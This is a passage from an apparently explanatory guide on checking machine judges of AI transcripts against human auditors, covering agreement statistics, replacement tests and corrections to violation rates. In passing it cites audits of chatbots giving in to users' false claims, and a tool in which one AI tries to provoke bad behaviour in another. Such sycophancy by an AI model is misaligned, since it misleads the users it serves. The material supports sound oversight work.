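### Comparing the judge with one person at a time

Comparing the judge with each auditor separately also avoids the consensus effect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* does this for yes-or-no labels from 14 published studies in political science. Its three authors and 13 language models each labelled 100 texts per study, using the same written instructions.

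| | Seven studies where people agreed more | Seven studies where people agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Average alpha between a model and a person | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The ranges leave out Mistral-7B, the oldest and weakest model. On the harder tasks, every other model agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other.

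The models also did worse on the texts that people disagreed about. The researchers held out one person and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. In the seven studies with better human agreement, the models matched the held-out person on 89% of texts when the other two agreed and 66% when they didn't. Because the held-out person had no part in sorting the texts, this comparison avoids the selection bias that He and colleagues found.

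In one study, researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and alpha between the people and several models rose to between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral-7B and another small model got worse, perhaps because the new instructions were longer and more complicated.

The researchers acknowledge that the human benchmark was fairly low. The three coders had no training, pilot or discussion, so a trained panel would probably have agreed more closely. The researchers also drafted the instructions with GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models they tested, so the wording may suit language models.

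Similar agreement doesn't make a judge interchangeable with a person either. Suppose 20 of 100 transcripts break the medicine rule. An auditor misses five violations and wrongly flags five clean transcripts, while a judge misses ten violations and flags no clean ones. Both are right on 90 transcripts, but the auditor reports a violation rate of 20% and the judge reports 10%.

### When people agree almost perfectly

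Even when people agree closely with each other, an automated score may not match their ratings. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EVOCOWORK*, tested AI agents on office work such as building spreadsheets and presentations. Fixed programs scored the files, but where layout mattered, a language model that could view the pages supplied 30% of the score. Three people then rated 60 outputs of each type and settled on a consensus.

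| Type of work | Alpha among three people | Average gap between automated score and consensus, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 0.981 | 3.8 |
| Several linked files | 0.983 | 7.4 |
| Documents | 0.994 | 8.5 |
| Presentations | 0.969 | 9.6 |

The alphas are so high that averaging the auditors' scores can have removed little noise, so most of the gap for documents must come from the scoring program. The cause is less clear for presentations, because the outputs ranged from missing files to finished work, and varied items raise alpha. If the scores had a standard deviation of 35 points, an alpha of 0.97 would leave one person's score with a standard error of about 6 points. The average gap between a held-out person's scores and the others' consensus would show how much of the 9.6 points is the scoring program's own error.

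Technical checks were misleading about which scorers to trust. The presentation scorer correctly gave zero to every empty or corrupt file, but its scores were the furthest from the human ratings. The spreadsheet scorer's were the closest, even though it gave zero to fewer than half of such files.

Gaps of this size could affect the benchmark's conclusions, because one method of improving the agents raised their overall score by 2.5 points and another by 0.5. An average absolute gap can't show whether the scoring errors favour one method's style of output, so a team should also report the average signed difference for each system.

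### A verdict that matched and a severity score that didn't

*The Granularity Gap* covers 8,830 answers from eight versions of Google's Gemini models to prompts that invited flattery or agreement with false claims. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was one of the eight. It scored each answer three times, from 1 to 5, for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal. The refusal scores also determined a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer gave in to the user.

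The audit's five raters, most of them the author's relatives, gave 236 ratings of 73 answers. The sample favoured answers on which the judge's own votes varied. The kappa of 0.71 has been withdrawn, and the average kappa between pairs of raters is 0.58 on the verdict and 0.21 on severity. The 0.58 excludes one pair because one of its raters gave the same label to all 18 answers that both had rated. Counting that pair as zero lowers the average to 0.52.

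The judge's verdicts compare with the human consensus as follows.

| | Judge: gave in | Judge: resisted |
|---|---|---|
| People: gave in | 6 | 3 |
| People: resisted | 0 | 64 |

The judge matched the consensus on 96% of answers, with a kappa of 0.78 (95% interval 0.42 to 1.00). But 64 of the 70 matches were answers that resisted the user, and the judge missed three of the nine that gave in. With so few cases, its long-run detection rate for answers that give in could be anywhere from about 35% to 88%.

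The values 0.78 and 0.58 do not show that the judge is more reliable than a person. Each answer had about three human ratings, so a held-out person would be compared with about two others. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, that person would reach about 0.65, which is well inside the judge's interval.

The judge did much worse on severity than on the verdict. Its scores had a rank correlation with the average human score of only 0.23 for sycophancy and 0.25 for refusal. These correlations are low partly because the five people agreed so poorly that their average is unreliable. The comparison still gives no good reason to trust the severity score of any single answer. According to the audit, readers should treat 0.78 as evidence about the verdict, not the severity scores.

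That matters because many of the audit's findings are averages of severity scores. The audit reports, for example, that the best of the newest models averaged 1.42 and a much older one 1.43. That comparison is valid only if the judge errs in the same way on both models, and 73 answers are too few to show that it does.

### A judge that agrees with itself

A team can also run the judge several times on the same transcripts. This measures how much its scores vary at random, much as repeat scores do for an auditor. It doesn't measure whether people would give the same scores.

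The judge in the Gemini audit was very consistent. Its three votes on the verdict were unanimous for about 98% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.81 for the two older generations of models and 0.84 for the newest. But it missed a third of the answers that people judged as giving in to the user.

Confusing the two quantities had already caused an error in the audit. Its first version reported kappas of 0.88 and 0.49 for these groups of models and concluded that the judge had become less reliable on newer ones. The author later found that the 0.49 came from a different judge's votes on 200 answers, and withdrew both the figures and the conclusion.

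Some machine judges are less consistent. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three open models on whether they could tell if summaries were consistent with the articles they summarised. Each model judged every summary three times. The paper measured accuracy against human labels, using the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Judge | Alpha between its own runs | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of the majority of three | Accuracy with randomness turned off |
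|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Random variation does some harm, because a majority of three runs was more accurate than one run for every judge. Turning off the randomness in the model's output makes repeated runs nearly identical but no more accurate, and in this test accuracy fell slightly. On a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot conversations, the judges' agreement with themselves across runs was low, with alphas of only 0.27 to 0.56.

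*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found much the same. Setting the temperature (which controls the randomness of a model's output) to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between a judge's repeated scores, but hardly changed how strict each judge was. Even the best judge beat a benchmark, based on how far two trained human raters differed, on only one of four sets of essays. Averaging more runs would have made the estimate of each judge's score more precise without correcting its bias.

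A machine judge can also reach the same verdict repeatedly while giving different reasons. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had language models check whether texts written for personnel departments followed instructions. Repeated verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. But for instructions that involved counting, such as word limits, the most common justification appeared in as few as 19% of runs, because the judge reported different counts. Consistent verdicts therefore don't show that the judge counted correctly, and Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for such checks.

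### Judges that agree with each other

Using several models as judges tests whether the scores depend on the choice of model. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another and a third scores the result. Three judge models from different companies scored each run from 1 to 10. Alpha, which measures their agreement, was between 0.63 and 0.75 for the three kinds of behaviour under study, but 0.15 or less for how realistic the scenario was.

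Slater and colleagues attribute the low figure for realism to the narrow range of the scores, not to poor agreement. Even so, the judges could not reliably tell which scenarios were more realistic. The researchers collected no human scores, so even 0.75 doesn't show how well the judges would match people.

*The Granularity Gap* reports that agreement between judges can depend on the kind of score. A second judge, DeepSeek V3, gave the same verdict as Gemini on 93.3% of 582 answers, but the average rank correlation between their severity scores was 0.55. Gemini's severity scores were 0.34 points higher on average.

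In a further test, four judges each scored 1,200 answers three times. Real differences between the answers accounted for 67% of the variance in the votes. About half of the rest came from differences between judges, and half from differences between one judge's repeated votes. Taking three votes from one model therefore reduces only the second source of noise. Taking one vote from each of three models would reduce both sources with the same number of votes.

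Judges can also share habits that come from the rubric. The sycophancy scale described only scores of 1, 3 and 5, and the four judges gave a 2 or a 4 on only 0.8% to 3.3% of votes. They were effectively using a three-point scale instead of a five-point one, which is a reason to write a description for every point.

Disagreement between machine judges helps find difficult transcripts. In the seven political science studies with better human agreement, two models drawn at random from the 13 would disagree on about 8% of the texts that the three people labeled unanimously, and on 25% of the texts where the people disagreed. An audit team could have its auditors start with the transcripts on which its machine judges disagree.

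It should also send them a random sample of the transcripts on which the judges agree, since two judges can make the same mistake.

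## Deciding whether a machine judge may replace an auditor

Comparing a machine judge with a held-out auditor shows how much they differ, but the company still has to decide how large a difference it can accept. Two statistical tests turn the comparison into a yes-or-no answer on whether the judge may replace an auditor. Both allow the judge to be slightly worse than a person because it costs much less.

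### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for panels of at least three auditors. It recommends using at least 30 transcripts, and 50 to 100 in most cases.

1. Hold out one auditor.
2. On each transcript, measure how well the held-out auditor and the judge each match the remaining auditors. For a yes-or-no verdict, this is the share of the others who gave the same verdict. For a graded score, it is the root-mean-square distance from the others' scores, which counts large gaps more heavily than small ones.
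3. Calculate the share of transcripts on which the judge does at least as well as the auditor, and the share on which the auditor does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract a margin from the auditor's share to allow for the judge's lower cost. Then use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the result.
5. Repeat this for every auditor, and correct for the number of tests.
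6. Accept the judge if it wins against at least half of the auditors.

On transcript 2 in the table of harm scores, Ana gave a 4 and the other three auditors gave 3, 5 and 2, so her distance from them is 1.41 points. A judge that gave a 3 would be 1.29 points from those three and would beat her on that transcript.

Suppose the judge is closer on 28 of 100 transcripts, Ana is closer on 28, and they tie on 44. Each then does at least as well as the other on 72% of transcripts. With a margin of 0.2, the judge wins against Ana (p = 0.005). With the same scores and a margin of 0.1, it doesn't (p = 0.09).

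Step 5 includes a correction because a judge that is compared with many auditors will probably beat some of them by luck. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins to 5%. A judge that beats exactly five of nine auditors needs a p-value of about 0.01 or less against each of the five.

#### Choosing the margin

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the auditors are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost the most. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

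The rule can be too lenient for a safety audit. A company often hires experts because mistakes would be serious, which is a reason to hold the judge to a stricter standard. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that a team can justify, and they list the consequences of mistakes as one possible justification. A team whose auditors are doctors could therefore defend a margin of 0.1, as long as it chose that margin before seeing the results.

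#### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With plain instructions, at least one model passed the test on eight of them. Some models passed on a ninth, ratings of machine-written summaries, after the researchers added four worked examples to the prompt. No model passed on the tenth, where people chose the better of two chatbot conversations.

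A machine judge can pass the test on a whole dataset but fail on particular criteria. In one dataset, people judged the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers. GPT-4o passed overall, but every model failed on four of the ten criteria, often ones that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. An audit team should run the test separately for each criterion and use the judge only for the criteria it passes.

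### A judge that never flags anything

The basic version of the test can fail badly when violations are rare. In the summary ratings, people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral, one of the weakest models overall, also gave mostly top scores and came out best on this criterion.

The health assistant is a more extreme case. In the second audit, all three auditors flagged 4 of the 100 transcripts, two flagged another 7, and only one flagged another 19. Suppose a judge passes every transcript without reading it. It loses to each auditor on the 4 transcripts that everyone flagged, ties on the 7 that two flagged, and beats each auditor on the transcripts that only that auditor flagged, about six on average. This useless judge wins against all three auditors with any of the three suggested margins.

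Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to the rarer labels in such cases. A team looking for rare violations should use the weighted version, or a test based on a coefficient that corrects for chance.

### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test also requires a record of who gave each score, and each auditor must have scored enough transcripts. Many large audits can't meet those conditions. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a test that requires only three or more human scores for each transcript, regardless of who gave them.

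1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the transcripts.
2. Draw three human scores for each transcript.
3. Make a copy of these scores in which the judge's score replaces one of the three.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human scores and for the mixed scores.
5. Subtract the all-human alpha from the mixed alpha, and add a margin.

The team repeats this several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats. The margin is

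margin = c × (k<sub>c</sub> / k) × (1 − R)

where R is the all-human alpha, k is the number of scores drawn for each transcript, and k<sub>c</sub> is the panel size for which the team chose c. By default, c is 0.1 and both panel sizes are 3, so the margin is a tenth of 1 − R.

Suppose the auditors' alpha is 0.62. Their disagreement, 1 − R, is 0.38, and the margin is 0.038. The judge may increase disagreement by a tenth, which would lower alpha to 0.582. The ratio k<sub>c</sub>/k reduces the margin for larger panels, where one score matters less. With six scores per transcript, the margin would be half as large.

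The judge that never flags anything fails this test. Replacing one auditor's verdicts with the judge's lowers alpha from 0.32 to 0.13, a drop of 0.19, and the margin allows a drop of only 0.07.

Omar and colleagues chose the default of 0.1 by simulating people and judges of known accuracy. Of the judges that were more accurate than the people, 88% passed the test with 100 items and 98% passed with 200. Fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges passed. About 100 items are therefore often enough, but yes-or-no verdicts need more.

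#### Results on twenty datasets

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, with up to 300 items from each. Not every model could handle every kind of input, which left 201 pairs of a judge and a dataset. When the models reasoned step by step, the judge passed in 71 of the 201 pairs (35%). When each judge used its best prompting method, the number rose to 95 (47%), though this probably includes some luck, since it takes the best of up to five attempts. The best single method, a majority vote over three prompts, passed in 83.

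The result depended more on the task than on the model. These four datasets show the range, using the step-by-step method.

| What people rated | Alpha among people | Highest alpha with a judge in the panel | Judges that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars given in restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.79 | All |
| Quality of image captions | 0.87 | 0.85 | None |
| Intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 0.61 | None |
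| Persuasiveness of arguments | 0.31 | 0.18 | None |

The margin becomes very strict when people agree closely. For the captions, where alpha was 0.87, the margin was only 0.013, and even the best judge fell short by more than that. The judges failed more clearly on the loneliness ratings, where people agreed almost perfectly and every judge disagreed with them.

One image dataset had correct answers, which allowed a direct check of the test. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when a question has a right answer, but most audit questions are less clear-cut than naming the object in a picture.

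#### Should the judge be allowed to agree too well?

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test that also replaces a person with a model and compares alphas. But it requires the two alphas to be equivalent, so a judge also fails if it makes the panel agree much more closely. The model tested was statistically indistinguishable from a person on film ratings (p = 0.004), but the test did not establish equivalence on data from the fact-checking site PolitiFact (p = 0.155).

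Equivalence is the right standard if the scores should reflect the range of human opinion. But for the medicine rule, the company wants consistent verdicts, so it has no reason to reject a judge for matching the panel more closely than a person would.

### Why a pass may not be enough

Both tests use the auditors as the standard, so neither can detect a mistake that the judge and the auditors share. They also lower the score of a judge that catches a kind of violation the whole panel overlooks.

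A pass also means little when the auditors barely agree. Suppose a judge replaces one of three auditors and assigns labels at random, in the same proportions as the auditors. Only one of the three pairs of scores on each transcript is then between two humans, and alpha falls to a third. If the auditors' alpha is 0.20, it falls by 0.13, which is more than the margin of 0.08, so the judge fails. If their alpha is 0.05, it falls by only 0.03 and the margin is 0.095, so a random judge will pass with enough transcripts. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha among people is at least 0.2. Jafari and colleagues found a negative alpha among psychiatrists scoring chatbots' boundaries, so passing a test against those scores would not be evidence in a judge's favor.

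A judge that matches the panel as a whole can still fail to match some groups within it. On the DICES collection of safety ratings, four models passed with their best prompts when the human scores came from all the raters. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx raters. Running 13 tests gives even a sound judge more chances to fail by bad luck, so a narrow failure is a reason to collect more ratings from that group before rejecting the judge.

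Trying many prompts can also produce false passes. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, tried 523 prompt configurations across 15 models to grade German students' answers, and models passed the Alternative Annotator Test on 90 of 103 grading criteria. A wide search is sensible, but the best-scoring prompt will have done well partly by luck. If 20 unsuitable prompts each had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. An audit team should choose its prompt on one set of transcripts and run the test on another.

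Finally, a pass shows that the judge can replace one of the nine auditors, not the whole panel. If it scored alone, its scores could be as unreliable as a single auditor's. It would also apply the same severity to every transcript, so a violation rate based on its flags could be wrong no matter how many transcripts it scored.

### Correcting a rate that the judge has counted

The team can correct such a rate if it knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. The judge's flags come from the violations it catches and the clean transcripts it wrongly flags:

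flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests. The team estimates the machine judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have also scored.

Suppose the judge flags 8% of the health assistant's conversations. In the human-scored sample, it caught 6 of 9 violations and flagged none of 64 clean transcripts, the same counts as in the sycophancy audit of Gemini models. Sensitivity is then 0.67 and specificity is 1, so the corrected rate is 0.08 / 0.67 = 12%.

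With only nine violations, the sensitivity could be between 0.35 and 0.88, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 23%, even if the specificity really is perfect.

The judge's specificity probably isn't perfect, and small errors in it matter when violations are rare. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of clean transcripts has more than a one-in-four chance of flagging none in a sample of 64 clean transcripts.

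| Specificity | Corrected rate if the judge flags 8% and sensitivity is 0.67 |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 12.0% |
| 0.98 | 9.3% |
| 0.95 | 4.9% |
| 0.92 | 0% |

With a limit of 5%, the assistant would fail on the first two rows and pass on the last two.

#### Choosing which transcripts people check

The team can avoid most of this uncertainty by sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately. Suppose the judge flags 80 of 1,000 conversations, and people check all 80 and confirm that each one is a violation. They also check a random 100 of the other 920 and find 4 violations that the judge missed. The corrected rate is 8% + 0.92 × 4% = 11.7%, with an interval of about 9% to 17%. The remaining uncertainty is about how many violations the judge missed, so checking more unflagged conversations would narrow the interval. If people checked 400 of them and found 16 violations, the estimate would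 be the same but the interval would be about 10% to 14%.

A correction for the judge's errors on one assistant may not work for another. If two assistants both break the rule in 12% of conversations, and the judge catches 67% of one assistant's violations and 90% of the other's, it will report rates of 8% and 10.8%. A team that compares assistants therefore needs a human-scored sample from each.

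### When the people disagree about the answer

A correction adjusts the judge's count to match the human scores, so if people disagree about what should count, the corrected result depends on whose scores the team uses.

*Where the Evidence Lives* shows how large this effect can be in its audit of Lita, a companion chatbot that stored notes about how it was changing. A fault in Lita's code kept it from merging repeated notes. The researchers had a language model judge which notes were redundant, and estimated from its judgments that working code would have merged 25.5% of the notes.

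Two people then labelled 100 pairs of notes, using the same wording as the judge's instructions. One marked 36 pairs as redundant and the other marked 24, with only nine pairs in common. Their kappa was 0.02. The researchers simulated the judge's errors instead of using the formula above. They changed its verdicts at random, at the rates implied by the human labels, and ran the merging process again.

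| Human reference | Share of the judge's "not redundant" verdicts that people overturned | Corrected merge rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 58 pairs on which both coders agreed | 4.9% | 37.5% | 22.0% to 55.7% |
| Coder B, all 100 pairs | 13.3% | 52.2% | 39.1% to 60.9% |
| Coder A, all 100 pairs | 25.0% | 63.0% | 53.3% to 69.0% |

The judge called 93% of the pairs it assessed "not redundant", so even a small change in how often people overturned that verdict had a large effect.

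None of the three corrected figures is well supported, because the coders agreed no more often than chance would predict. When this happens in an audit, the team has to clarify the rule and have people label the sample again, because a better correction method won't help. If the team can't do that, it should report the full range of corrected figures.

A correction also applies only to the exact prompt the team tested. When the researchers translated the judge's instructions from Japanese into English, the share of 398 pairs it labeled redundant fell from 5.8% to 0.3%.

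### Sending split verdicts to people

The company can have several machine judges score the transcripts and ask people to score the ones on which the judges disagree.

*AURA-EVAL* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that help to assess this plan. It tested how AI agents act when a task becomes risky, using language models to judge whether each agent recognised the risk, what kind of action it took and whether the action was safe. To validate the judges, three people independently labelled 243 of the agents' outputs, and five models judged the same outputs. The judge figures below cover the 226 outputs that had both a human reference label and a most common verdict among the judges.

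| What they judged | Agreement among people | Judges' most common verdict matched the human label | Same, when all five judges agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent recognised the risk | 63.8% | 68.2% | 94.7% |
| Type of action | 78.4% | 81.6% | 100% |
| Safety of the action | 88.9% | 78.6% | 97.4% |
| Overall | 77.1% | 76.5% | 97.7% |

When the judges were unanimous, they nearly always agreed with people. The published percentages imply that when the judges disagreed with each other, their most common verdict matched the human label only about 46% to 64% of the time. On safety, the judges as a group matched the human label less often than individual people matched each other, although a consensus is normally easier to match than one person's judgment. The sample deliberately included outputs that split the judges, so agreement was probably higher across the full benchmark.

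Shang and colleagues excluded outputs without a majority verdict from their main results. Doing this in an audit could distort the violation rate, because the cases that divide the judges are likely to be difficult. Sending those cases to people instead keeps them in the count.

People should also check some of the unanimous verdicts. Even a 2.3% error rate would mean about 19 missed violations among 820 conversations that every judge passed. If only 5% of conversations break the rule, those 19 would be a large share of the violations.

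Here is how the plan could work for 1,000 of the health assistant's conversations.

| Judges' verdicts | Conversations | Checked by people | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 150 | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| All flagged it | 30 | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| All passed it | 820 | 200, at random | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 380 | 59 | 65 |

The estimated violation rate is 6.5%. Allowing for the uncertainty in the random sample of 200, it is between about 5.9% and 8.6%, so the assistant exceeds the 5% limit. People read 380 conversations instead of 1,000. If the interval had included 5%, the team should have used any extra reading time on the 620 unread conversations, which every judge had passed.
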